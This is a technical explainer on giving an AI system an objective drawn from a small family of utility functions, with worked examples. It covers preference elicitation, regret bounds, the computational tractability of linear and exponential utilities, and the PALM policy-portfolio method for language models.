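# Restricting an AI system's objective to a small family of utility functions: tractability, preference elicitation and loss

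## Utility functions, candidate families and the three sources of loss

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf needs an objective, a standard for comparing courses of action. Designers can write that objective by hand, or let the system learn it from data with few limits on its form. They can also choose a small, well-understood family of possible objectives in advance, then ask the person questions to find the right one. This idea has roots in decision analysis, the study of how to help people make hard choices, and researchers now apply versions of it to large language models. A smaller family takes fewer answers to search, and some kinds of objective are much easier to optimize than others. However, the person's real preferences may not match any objective in the family.

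### Expected utility, questions and policies

Each candidate is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of its possible outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Suppose a walker assigns 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet, and the chance of rain is 60%. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the numbers are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so the walker should leave it.

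So the numbers have to reflect the strength of the preferences as well as the order of the outcomes. The classic way to measure strength is the standard gamble, which *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) describes for medical decisions. A person chooses between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and the interviewer varies the odds until the person no longer cares which. The first walker is indifferent when the gamble has a 50% chance of the best outcome, and the second when it has a one-in-three chance. Leaving the umbrella at home is a gamble with a 40% chance of the best outcome, so the first walker should refuse it and the second should accept it.

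Preference elicitation means finding out someone's utility function by asking questions. Most people find it hard to name exact odds, so Chajewska and colleagues instead ask yes-or-no questions about whether one outcome is better than another, or better than a gamble at given odds. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) add in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* that people often have neither the ability nor the patience to give a full utility function, and that a good decision usually needs only part of one.

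Many systems make a series of choices and are evaluated by their policy, a complete plan for what to do in each situation. In the prenatal testing problem that Chajewska and colleagues study, one policy is to take a first test, stop if it is negative, and otherwise take a second test and act on its result. Each policy gives the 22 possible outcomes different probabilities, and its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Engineers often supply the utility piece by piece, as a reward function. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard set-up, in which the reward function scores every step, a discount factor shrinks the scores of later steps, and a policy's value is the average total of the discounted scores. For a language model, the reward function typically scores a whole response to a prompt.

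All of this assumes that maximizing expected utility is the right way to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), describes it as the prevailing theory, but philosophers have challenged how it handles infinite values, goods that cannot be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion.

### What makes a family small

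A family can be small because it has few members. Chajewska and colleagues start from a database of patients' utility functions and observe that these often fall into a few qualitatively different kinds. They cluster the functions and use one utility function to represent each cluster, so the candidate family is a short list.

A family can also have infinitely many members but few adjustable weights. The usual case is linear utility, which *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) defines as the sum of a policy's values on each objective, with each value multiplied by that objective's weight. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, apply linear utility to language models, with objectives such as helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. Their weights are never negative and add up to one, so three objectives leave only two numbers to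 find. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, also use a weighted sum, but they learn the objectives from many people's rankings and then fit only the weights to each new person.

The family can also be limited to utility functions with a simple structure. Boutilier and colleagues use sums of small terms, each depending on a few features. A product with twenty yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 configurations, and a "flat" utility function needs a separate number for each. If each term covers two neighbouring features, the sum needs only nineteen tables of four numbers, or 76 numbers in all.

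A family of utility functions can be easy to optimize but hard to elicit, or the reverse. Such a sum is far easier to optimize than a flat function, but seventy-six numbers is still a lot to ask anyone about. With a list of three flat functions, a couple of good questions may settle which one is right, but finding the best configuration for it may still mean checking a million configurations. The covering number measures short lists and adjustable formulas on the same scale. It is the smallest number of members such that every other member lies within some chosen distance of one of them. For example, a single weight between 0 and 1 can take infinitely many values, but five of them (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) come within 0.1 of all the rest.

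### Regret

Regret is how much lower the chosen policy scores than the best possible policy under the person's true utility function. Chajewska and colleagues call it utility loss.

Suppose a system must choose between plans A, B and C, and the person's utility function may be u1, u2 or u3. The highest score any plan gets is 10 under u1, 10 under u2 and 6 under u3. A plan's regret under each function is the highest score minus that plan's score.

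| Plan | Score under u1 | Score under u2 | Score under u3 | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Regret under u3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Plan C is best only for u3, but it never loses more than 3, so it is selected by minimax regret, the rule of picking the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is also asymmetric, as Chajewska and colleagues point out. Following u3's best plan loses 3 when the truth is u1, while following u1's best plan loses 2 when the truth is u3.

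A ranking alone could not produce this table. Someone with utility u1 ranks A above C above B, but that order doesn't show whether C is almost as good as A or far worse. Boutilier and colleagues use numerical utilities for this reason, since without them a system cannot determine how bad an imperfect choice is or whether another question is worth asking.

Regrets in different columns can be compared only if the utility functions share a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change how it ranks plans, but multiplying u3's scores by five raises the regret of plan A under u3 from 2 to 10. Chajewska and colleagues set the best outcome to 1 and the worst to 0, and they take the death of the pregnant woman as the worst, presuming that it is equally bad for everyone. This scale is a convention rather than a measurement, and if utilities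 only represent a person's own preferences, as most decision theorists hold, there is no clear way to check it.

### Three losses and one bound

The system can lose value in three ways. Approximation loss arises because no member of the family matches the true utility function. Elicitation loss arises because the questions did not identify the best member. Planning loss arises because the system cannot compute the best policy for the chosen member. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, similarly divide a learning algorithm's error into approximation, estimation and optimization error, and *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) applies much the same division to neural networks.

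Each loss can occur alone in the three-plan example. If the family holds only u1 and u2 but the true function is u3, the system chooses plan A or B even with perfect questioning and planning, and the person loses 2. If the family holds all three and the true function is u1, but muddled answers lead the system to u2, it follows plan B and the person loses 10. If the system correctly settles on u1 but its search stops at plan C, the person loses 3.

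A simple bound covers all three together. Say that two utility functions are within η of each other if their numbers for every outcome differ by at most η. An expected utility is a weighted average, so the two functions' values for any policy then differ by at most η as well. Let t be the true utility function, f the closest member of the family and g the member that the system settles on. Write t(P) for the expected utility of policy P under t, and likewise for g. Suppose that

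- t and f are within η of each other,
- f and g are within ε of each other, and
- the policy P that the system follows falls short of the best policy for g by at most ω, as measured by g.

Then the regret is at most 2(η + ε) + ω. To prove it, let P* be the best policy for the true utility function.

1. Going from t to f changes any policy's value by at most η, and going from f to g changes it by at most ε. So t and g differ by at most η + ε on every policy.
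2. Apply this to the best policy: t(P*) ≤ g(P*) + (η + ε).
3. Under g, P* cannot beat g's own best policy, and P is within ω of that one: g(P*) ≤ g(P) + ω.
4. Apply step 1 again, now to the policy that the system follows: g(P) ≤ t(P) + (η + ε).
5. Put steps 2 to 4 together: t(P*) ≤ t(P) + 2(η + ε) + ω. Subtracting t(P) from both sides leaves the regret on the left.

The mismatch between t and g counts twice because g may underestimate the value of the best policy and overestimate the value of the one the system follows. Planning error counts once because ω is already a gap between two policies on a single scale. Kim and colleagues prove a version of this for weighted sums of rewards by the same argument. If every weight is off by at most δ, the policy that is best for the wrong weights loses at most 2δR, where R is the largest total reward, ignoring signs, that any policy earns across the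 objectives. With weights off by at most 0.02 and R equal to 10, the loss is at most 0.4. If the training procedure falls short of the best policy for the wrong weights, that shortfall is added to the bound.

No smaller bound holds in general. For example, suppose two policies, X and Y, have true utilities of 3.5 and 0. The closest family member assigns them 2.5 and 1, and the member the system selects assigns them 2 and 1.5, so η is 1 and ε is 0.5. A planner with ω = 0.5 may return Y, and the regret is then 3.5, which equals the bound.

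This case also shows that attributing loss to a single source can mislead. An exact planner would have picked X under either family member, so the entire 3.5 counts as planning loss, even though the planner's choice was only 0.5 below the best option under the utility function it was given. Errors in that function had made X and Y look almost equally good, so a small planning error was enough to change the choice. The term 2η caps the approximation loss. When η is above zero, 2ε and ω do not separately cap the other two losses, although their sum with 2η still caps the total loss.

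The guarantee is often very loose. Suppose each plan in the table is a single outcome, the true utility function is u3, and the family contains only u1 and u2. Each candidate differs from u3 by as much as 6, so the bound is 12, but the actual loss is 2.

η and ε need to be measured carefully for reward functions. Errors accumulate over steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward function that is off by 0.01 at every step can be off by 1 in total. Skalse and colleagues add that the raw distance between reward functions can mislead. A reward function and a large multiple of it are far apart but rank all policies identically, while a tiny multiple of it and the negative of that multiple are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. The bound still holds in the second case, but only because the rewards are so small that every regret is small too. They therefore standardize reward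 functions before measuring, which gives a distance that bounds worst-case regret from above and below.

### What a larger family changes

Adding members to a family can reduce η but cannot increase it, because the member that was closest before is still in the family. In the example, adding u3 to a family of u1 and u2 cuts the loss from 2 to 0 for a person with utility u3.

However, the same answers must now distinguish between more candidates, which tends to raise ε. One well-chosen yes-or-no question can separate u1 from u2, but it can't separate all three candidates. Suppose a person with utility u1 gives an answer that leaves both u1 and u3 open, and the system settles on u3. Plan C then gives that person a loss of 3, whereas with the smaller family they would have lost nothing. Bottou and Bousquet report the same pattern in machine learning. They also find that computing time rises,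 so ω can grow too if computing time is fixed.

Barreto and colleagues derive a bound in which the penalty for a larger family depends on the logarithm of its covering number, so a family can grow a good deal before the need for data becomes serious. If everyone has the same preferences, allowing for individual differences gains nothing and generally makes the bound worse. They also tested models on 500 simulated users who each ranked ten pairs of responses. A linear model that fitted only 32 weights per user predicted further choices correctly about 70% of the time. More flexible nonlinear models did poorly, and the researchers suggest this was probably because they had too many parameters for ten examples. The test favored the linear model because the simulated users also chose by a weighted sum, which left little approximation loss for a richer family to remove.

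ε tends to grow as the family gets larger, but it doesn't always. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes larger families as commonly associated with larger estimation error, and *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) argues that the tradeoff is not universal. A new candidate does no harm if the first question would rule it out anyway. ε grows when new candidates are hard to tell apart from existing members but recommend a different policy.

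Asking more questions can reduce ε but not η. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar result in a simulation where the simulated answers came from correct descriptions of behaviour, but the learner fitted its reward function to slightly wrong ones. More comparisons reduced the statistical error but did not remove the effect of the wrong descriptions. Likewise, if a system considers only u1 and u2, a person with utility u3 could answer a thousand questions and still end up with plan A or plan B and a loss of 2.

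## Which utility functions make the best decision computable

How hard it is to compute the best policy depends much more on the shape of the candidate utility functions than on how many there are. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (Haase and Kiefer, 2014) illustrates this with travel plans. Finding the plan with the lowest expected travel time takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A traveller who must arrive within 15 hours has a different utility function, 1 for arriving in time and 0 for arriving late. The plan with the lowest expected time may then be the wrong one, since walking can be more likely to meet the deadline than waiting for a bus that is usually faster. Planning for such limits is also much harder. When the condition may combine several limits (under 15 hours, say, or between 20 and 22), Haase and Kiefer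 prove that the general problem is EXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

The candidate family in that problem has only one member, so there is nothing left to ask the traveller. Linear utility functions, by contrast, form an infinite family, and all of them are easy to plan for.

### Planning backwards

The standard method for summed rewards is dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works back to the first. Suppose a trader wants the highest expected total earnings over two weeks. In week 1 the trader can rent a market stall, which brings in 0 or 10 with equal probability, or do an odd job for 4. In week 2 the trader can take a steady job that pays 8 or a risky one that pays 0 or 20 with equal probability.

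In week 2 the risky job pays 10 on average and the steady one pays 8, so the risky job is better and reaching week 2 is worth 10. In week 1 the stall is therefore worth 5 + 10 = 15 and the odd job is worth 4 + 10 = 14. The best policy is to choose the stall in week 1 and the risky job in week 2.

In general, let V(s, h) be the most that a system can expect to earn from step h onwards in situation s. Then

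V(s, h) = the largest value, over the available actions, of (average immediate reward + average of V(s′, h + 1) over the possible next situations s′).

This is correct at the last step, where only the immediate reward is left. If it is correct for step h + 1, then no policy that takes a given action at step h can earn more than the amount in brackets, and a policy that continues optimally earns exactly that amount. So it is also correct for step h and, by induction, for every step.

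The argument relies on two properties of sums. First, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so one number per situation can summarize the whole future. Second, whatever the system has already earned adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which option is best.

A policy assigns an action to each situation at each step, so ten situations, two actions and ten steps give 2^100 policies, or about 10^30. Dynamic programming finds the best one with about 2,000 multiplications.

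All of this also holds for linear utility. If a person gives speed a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, the weighted sum of the two scores at each step is a reward function, and the same calculation works for any other weights.

### When past earnings matter

Now suppose the trader owes 10 in rent at the end of week 2 and pays a penalty of 1 for every unit of shortfall. The utility of a total is the total minus any shortfall below 10, so ending with 8 has a utility of 8 − 2 = 6, and ending with nothing has a utility of −10. The expected utility of each job in week 2 now depends on what the trader earned in week 1.

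| Earned in week 1 | Steady job | Risky job | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 5 | Steady |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | Steady |
| 10 | 18 | 20 | Risky |

The best policy is to rent the stall, then take the steady job if the stall brought in nothing and the risky job if it brought in 10. Its expected utility is (6 + 20)/2 = 13. A policy that ignores past earnings gets 12.5 at most. Ordinary dynamic programming can't find the better policy, because it doesn't keep track of past earnings and so stores only one best action for week 2.

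One kind of curved utility, the exponential utility −e^(−bx), avoids this problem. Here x is the total and b is a positive number that measures aversion to risk. If the trader has already earned c and will earn a further Z, the utility is −e^(−b(c + Z)), which equals e^(−bc) times −e^(−bZ). Past earnings multiply the utility of every option by the same positive factor, so they again leave the ranking unchanged.

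The system can then plan backwards using each gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is as good as the gamble. With b = 0.1, the risky job's certainty equivalent is 5.66, so the steady job is better whatever happened in week 1. The stall's is 3.80, slightly less than the odd job pays. This trader takes both safe jobs and ends with 12.

Howard and Matheson worked out this kind of planning in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972), with one procedure for processes of limited length and another for processes that run indefinitely. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade later studied which other criteria can be planned for in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023). They proved that for processes with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous criteria that dynamic programming always optimizes exactly are the linear and exponential utilities,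 or criteria that rank policies in the same way.

Their proof starts from two conditions that any such criterion must meet. If one gamble is better than another, it must stay at least as good when

- both are mixed with the same third gamble, because the system chooses its action in each situation without regard to the situations it might have reached instead, and
- the same amount is added to both, because the system chooses without regard to what it has already earned.

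By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a strict version of the first condition, together with continuity, reduces the criterion to an expected utility. The second condition then restricts the utility function u, because adding a constant c to every total must not change the ranking of gambles. Two utility functions rank all gambles the same way only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so u(x + c) = a(c) × u(x) + d(c) for every c. The only continuous increasing functions that satisfy this equation are straight lines and exponentials.

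The trader's week-2 decision lacks information about the past, and storing more about the future does not help. Marthe and colleagues allow the algorithm to keep the entire probability distribution of future rewards for each situation, and the result is the same.

Evaluating a fixed policy is easier than finding the best one. For example, dynamic programming can compute the average of a given policy's squared total reward, and therefore the variance of its total reward, but it cannot reliably find the policy that does best by such measures.

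Discounting narrows the list further because it makes a given gamble matter less the later it comes, so the exponential utility no longer treats the gamble the same way at every step. Planners can still handle this by changing the risk parameter from step to step, but the best action then depends on the time step as well as the situation.

Exponential utility is therefore attractive for a candidate family. One adjustable number covers a range of attitudes to risk, and planning still takes little computation. But under any given exponential utility, a person accepts or refuses the same gambles whether rich or poor, and none describes the trader with rent to pay. Limiting a system to linear and exponential utilities makes planning easier but causes an approximation loss of at least 0.5 for that trader (13 against 12.5).

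### Keeping a running total

The alternative is to put past earnings back into the description of the situation. "Week 2" then becomes three situations: week 2 with 0, 4 or 10 earned so far. *Risk-averse optimization of total rewards in Markovian models using deviation measures* (Baier, Piribauer and Starke, 2024) applies this method to utilities like the trader's, with a penalty below a threshold. It replaces each reward with the change in utility it causes. Earning 8 after earning nothing moves the trader's utility from −10 to 6, so the new reward is 16, while earning 8 after earning 10 gives a new reward of only 8. These changes add up to the final utility minus the starting one, so the objective is a sum again and ordinary dynamic programming applies. The system can stop tracking past earnings once the total passes the threshold, because there is no penalty beyond that point.

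In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues extend the idea to discounted rewards and to many more objectives, such as the average of the worst outcomes. They call the running total "stock" and combine it with methods that track whole distributions. They trained a single agent that could reach various chosen final scores in the video game Pong, using the stock to specify the target score. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) uses the same method with more general forms of discounting.

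The difficulty is the number of possible totals. In a plan with sixty steps, a coin toss might decide whether each step adds a fixed amount or nothing. The expected total is easy to compute because it is half the sum of the amounts. The expected rent penalty depends on how many of the 2^60 combinations fall below the threshold, and by how much. If the amounts are whole numbers up to 100, there are at most 6,001 different totals, and a table can hold them all. If they are long, irregular numbers, nearly every combination may have its own total.

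Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether the expected utility reaches a given level is PP-hard, even when the utility function has a single kink and there are no choices to make. PP is a class of problems that involve counting over exponentially many cases. It contains NP, so an efficient exact method would also solve every problem in NP efficiently. Haase and Kiefer prove the same hardness for the chance of staying within a single budget.

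But this hardness depends on large, precise numbers. Baier and colleagues' method takes time polynomial in the size of the model and in the threshold's value, so it is practical for a threshold of 13 but not for one with thirty digits. They tested it on a protocol that computers in a network use to elect a leader. Tracking a running total up to 13 increased the largest model from about 18 million states to 240 million, and computing the best policy took about 40 minutes on a desktop machine.

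Rounding often helps too. Suppose a process has sixty steps that each pay up to 1,000,000. Rounding every payment to the nearest thousand reduces the number of possible totals from about 60 million to about 60,000, and changes no total by more than 30,000. The trader's utility never changes more than twice as fast as the total, so rounding changes no policy's expected utility by more than 60,000. By the argument behind the bound on regret, the policy chosen using rounded payments loses at most 120,000, or 0.2% of the largest possible total. This guarantee does not extend to the traveller with a strict 15-hour limit, because a tiny rounding error can turn a 1 into a 0. A kink in the utility function is therefore a much less serious problem for approximate planning than a jump.

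Some common ways to express caution are not expected utilities. Penalizing the variance of the total reward is one, because how much an outcome adds to the variance depends on the policy's average. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, show that finding the highest average reward under a limit on variance is NP-hard. Limiting variance can also make it optimal to turn down reward. In their two-step example, the first step pays 0 or 1 at random, and the system chooses between 0 and 1 at the second. If the variance must be zero, the best policy takes the 1 after a first payment of 0 and turns it down after a first payment of 1, so that the total is always 1. Baier and colleagues find that penalizing only deviations below the average can also reward a system for throwing away money, a defect that the trader's fixed threshold does not have.

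### Learning from samples

So far, we have assumed that the system knows the probability of every outcome. Often it has to estimate these probabilities, and some utility functions that are easy to plan with are difficult or impossible to learn with.

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) determines which utility functions are learnable within a broad class of risk measures, the optimized certainty equivalents. Suppose a person who faces an uncertain amount X can take an amount η for certain now and evaluate the rest, X − η, with a risk-averse utility function u. The optimized certainty equivalent is the highest achievable value of η plus the expected utility of X − η. Different choices of u give different risk measures, including the exponential risk measure, the average of the worst outcomes, and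 a version of mean minus variance.

Adding a fixed sum to X raises the optimized certainty equivalent by exactly that sum, so past earnings again don't affect any comparison. Mortensen and Talebi apply the measure at every step to the value of what comes next, which makes dynamic programming work for the whole class. It also changes the objective. Controlling risk at every step tends to produce more cautious behaviour than controlling the risk of the final total, and whether that is desirable depends on the application.

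In their setting, rewards are discounted and the system can use a simulator to sample what happens after any action in any situation. Some finite number of samples is enough to find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, whatever the true probabilities are, if and only if u is finite for every possible loss. The exceptions are special cases that amount to maximizing the plain average.

Judging an action only by its worst possible outcome corresponds to setting u to minus infinity for any loss, and it shows why infinite losses cause trouble. Suppose an action leads with probability p to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 at every later step, and otherwise to a bad state, which gives no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action is worth 9 if p is exactly 1 and 0 if p is 0.999999. A thousand samples from the second process would include no failures about 99.9% of the time.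 Since p can be even closer to 1, no fixed number of samples is enough to distinguish p = 1 from every p below 1.

Learning can require a very large number of samples even when u is finite. Mortensen and Talebi's bound on that number grows with the square of u's value at the largest possible loss. That loss is about 100 when the discount factor is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. At that loss, u is −1,000 for the average of the worst tenth of outcomes and about −220,000 for an exponential utility with a risk parameter of 0.1, so the bound is almost 50,000 times larger for the exponential utility. Exponential utility is the only curved utility that suits ordinary dynamic programming, but it can be among the hardest to learn with. Earlier work had found a lower bound for it that also grows exponentially with the time horizon, so the large number of samples is not just a weakness of the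 proof.

### Concave utilities of behaviour

*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies utilities that depend on how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Summed reward is the special case in which each action taken in a given situation adds a fixed amount. Other cases include imitating an expert's pattern of visits and exploring as evenly as possible.

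For example, suppose a guard robot picks one of two rooms each night, and its objective is minus the sum of the squared gaps between each room's share of visits and one half. Always choosing the same room scores −0.5, while tossing a coin scores 0, so the best policy is random. An expected utility never requires a random policy, because a mixture of two policies scores the average of their scores. Methods that only look for the single best action in each situation therefore fail on this objective.

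Concavity makes these problems manageable because a concave function has no local maximum below its global maximum. A system can therefore keep improving its policy in small steps without getting stuck. At each step, Lin and colleagues' method computes how much the objective would rise with slightly more visits to each situation, and uses those numbers as temporary rewards. If the robot currently picks room A with probability 0.8, the temporary reward is −0.6 for room A and +0.6 for room B, so the next policy visits B more often.

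They prove that the number of trial runs needed to come within ε of the best policy grows as 1/ε⁴ if the system collects fresh data for every update, and as 1/ε² if it reuses old data, up to an extra error that depends on the class of policies. Halving ε takes sixteen times as many runs in the first case and four times as many in the second. The 1/ε² rate matches the known rate for ordinary summed rewards. The proofs assume that the objective is smooth and that a few known features describe how the environment behaves.

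The trader's utility is also concave, but as a function of total earnings, and it is PP-hard to evaluate exactly. Lin and colleagues' result doesn't cover it, because you can't tell from how often the trader takes each job whether the risky weeks followed good weeks or bad ones.

### Many attributes

The same questions arise for a single decision whose outcome has many attributes, such as configuring a computer or choosing a holiday. If utility is additive, with one term for each attribute, the system can pick the best level of each attribute separately. With twenty yes-or-no features, that takes twenty comparisons.

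Additive utility requires a strong assumption about people's preferences. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) explains that it holds only if the person is indifferent between any two gambles when each attribute level is equally likely in both. For example, a coin toss between a laptop with a charger and nothing gives a 50% chance of a laptop and a 50% chance of a charger, and so does a coin toss between a laptop alone and a charger alone. Most people would much prefer the first toss, so an additive function cannot describe their preferences.

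Generalized additive utility, the kind of sum that Boutilier and colleagues use, can represent such people's preferences because its terms cover groups of attributes that may overlap. One term could cover the laptop and charger, and another the charger and the type of socket. The extremes are additive utility, where every group contains a single attribute, and a flat function, where one group contains all the attributes and every outcome has its own number. Braziunas and Boutilier argue that most realistic problems fall between these extremes.

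Dynamic programming can exploit this structure by working through attributes instead of time steps. The earlier product has twenty yes-or-no features and a term for each pair of neighbours. Feature 1 appears only in the term it shares with feature 2, so the system finds the best setting of feature 1 for each setting of feature 2, records the two scores, and never needs to consider feature 1 again. It then does the same for feature 2, and so on. Each of the nineteen terms requires four checks, so the system makes 76 checks instead of more than a million.

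This works because the groups form a chain. If every pair among the twenty features has its own term, the function still needs only 760 numbers, but eliminating one feature now ties all the others together. Problems of this form include splitting a network into two parts with as many links as possible between them, which is NP-hard. A function with a short description can therefore still make planning hard. The method's speed depends on how the groups overlap, and it stays fast as long as each elimination involves only a few other features.

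Constraints can make even an additive utility function hard to maximize. Choosing the most valuable set of items within a fixed budget is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. As with the trader, the system can solve it by keeping a running total of the money spent, which is practical if prices are modest whole numbers.

A flat utility function assigns a separate number to every bundle of items. With fifty optional items, that means 2^50 numbers, about a quadrillion, and eliciting them takes exponentially many answers. The system might also have to check every bundle to find the best one, because the function could be 1 for a single bundle and 0 for all the others, and the zeros would give no clue to where it is.

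### When there is no best policy

Some utility functions have no best policy for a computer to find. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that can press a button once for a reward. The undiscounted reward for pressing it at step t is 1 − 1/t, which is 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.999 at step 1,000. Whichever step the agent plans to press at, it would do better to wait one more step, but if it waits forever it gets nothing.

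The problem arises because the utility function is discontinuous. Waiting a million steps and then pressing is worth almost 1, while waiting forever is worth 0, although the two histories are identical for the first million steps. Wyeth and Hutter show that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough opening stretch of any history nearly determines its utility. Discounting restores continuity in this example. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent should press at step 4, because any further waiting loses more from delay than it gains. A fixed deadline also works, because the agent then presses at the last permitted step.

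Without either, regret has to be measured against the limit of 1, which no policy reaches. Pressing at step t leaves a regret of 1/t, so the designer can make the planning loss as small as they like, but not zero.

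## Covering a continuous range of trade-offs with a few policies

With linear utility, a system can plan for any one set of weights, but there are infinitely many sets. If each new set means fine-tuning a language model again, no developer can prepare a separate policy for every user. A developer can instead build a portfolio, a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every utility function in a larger family. Kim and colleagues present PALM, an algorithm that builds portfolios covering every possible weighting of a fixed list of rewards. They prove limits on how many policies PALM needs and how much value it loses.

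A portfolio also helps people who can't state their weights. Someone who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness might ask for weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and find that the resulting model doesn't behave as intended. With a portfolio, they can compare a few finished models instead.

### Why nearby weights can share a policy

PALM relies on a finer version of the 2δR bound on the loss from slightly wrong weights, one that allows larger errors in larger weights. As before, R is the largest total reward that any policy earns across the objectives.

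Let v₁, …, v_d be the person's true weights on d objectives, and let w₁, …, w_d be weights for which the system already has the best policy. Suppose that for every objective i

|wᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ ρvᵢ + δ.

Then, under the true weights, the existing policy falls short of the best possible score V by at most 2ρV + 2δR.

In the proof, rᵢ(P) is policy P's average reward on objective i, and v(P) and w(P) are its weighted scores. We assume that no average reward is negative.

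1. For any policy P, the scores v(P) and w(P) differ by at most the sum of |wᵢ − vᵢ| × rᵢ(P). By the condition above, this is at most ρ times v(P) plus δ times P's total reward. Since v(P) ≤ V and the total is at most R, the two scores differ by at most ξ = ρV + δR.
2. Let P_v and P_w be the best policies for the two sets of weights. Then w(P_w) ≥ w(P_v) ≥ v(P_v) − ξ = V − ξ.
3. Apply step 1 to P_w: v(P_w) ≥ w(P_w) − ξ ≥ V − 2ξ.

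For example, if V is 8, R is 15, ρ is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the person loses at most 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1.

Fine-tuning often subtracts a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the penalty never exceeds F, the weighted reward in step 1 can be as high as V + F, which adds 2ρF to the bound.

Kim and colleagues' proof assumes, without stating it, that rewards are never negative, but rewards can be negative in one of their experiments. In that case, the same steps give a weaker bound of 2(ρ + δ)R, where R is calculated from the absolute values of the rewards.

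### How PALM builds a portfolio

PALM starts by choosing a grid of weights. Even spacing works badly for small weights. With a spacing of 0.1, the point (0.9, 0.1) is as close as any to (0.95, 0.05), but it doubles the second weight. Proportional spacing avoids this, but the points get closer together as the weights approach zero. For example, matching a weight of 0.01 to within 10% requires a point within 0.001 of it.

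PALM therefore uses proportional steps down to a cut-off α and then jumps to zero. With steps of 40% and a cut-off of 0.2, the allowed values are 0, 0.2, 0.28, 0.39, 0.55, 0.77 and 1. PALM sets one objective to 1, lets the others take any of these values, and divides by the total so that the weights sum to 1. For example, (1, 0.2) becomes (0.83, 0.17). For two objectives, this gives 13 pairs of weights.

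Every possible set of weights is then close enough to some grid point for the lemma to apply, with ρ equal to the step size and δ equal to dα. Optimizing a policy at every grid point would therefore produce a portfolio, but it could take thousands of training runs. PALM's lazy search avoids most of them by keeping two numbers for each point. The floor is the best score that any policy found so far achieves there. It is cheap to compute, because a policy's average rewards need measuring only once and can then be reweighted. The ceiling is an upper limit on what any policy could score. PALM has three ways of certifying a ceiling and uses the lowest:

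- **Distance.** Moving from a solved point to another point raises the best score by at most R times the largest change in any weight.
- **Averaging.** If a point lies between solved points, its best score is at most the matching average of theirs. This is because a single policy's score changes in a straight line as the weights change, and at each solved point it can't exceed the best score there.
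- **Closeness.** By the lemma, a policy from a nearby solved point scores almost as much as the best policy, so the best score is at most (v(P_w) + 2δR + 2ρF)/(1 − 2ρ), provided that ρ is below one half.

Suppose the objectives are helpfulness and brevity, and PALM has optimized one policy for each alone and one for an even mix. Policy H earns average rewards of 10 for helpfulness and 2 for brevity, policy M earns 8 and 7, and policy S earns 3 and 8. The upper bounds below are calculated by averaging.

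| Weight on helpfulness | Score of H | Score of M | Score of S | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 7.75 | 4.25 | 8.75 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 7.25 | 6.75 | 7.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

At a weight of 0.75, policy H scores 8, which is 91% of the ceiling. With a tolerance of 10%, PALM doesn't need to train a policy for that point. These three policies come within 10% of the ceiling at every weight. The gap is largest at a weight of 5/7, where H and M both score 7.71 and the ceiling is 8.57.

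If some points fail the test, PALM trains a policy at the point with the largest shortfall, updates all the floors and ceilings, and checks again. Once every point passes, it prunes the portfolio by repeatedly keeping the policy that covers the most remaining points. With a tolerance of 15%, it could drop S from the example, because M scores 7 out of a possible 8 even for someone who cares only about brevity.

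### The size bound

Kim and colleagues prove that, for tolerances μ and α, PALM's portfolio contains at most

d × (2 + (6/μ) log(1/α))^(d−1)

policies, where log is the natural logarithm. For every set of weights, at least one of them scores at least (1 − 2μ)V − 3dαR − 2μF.

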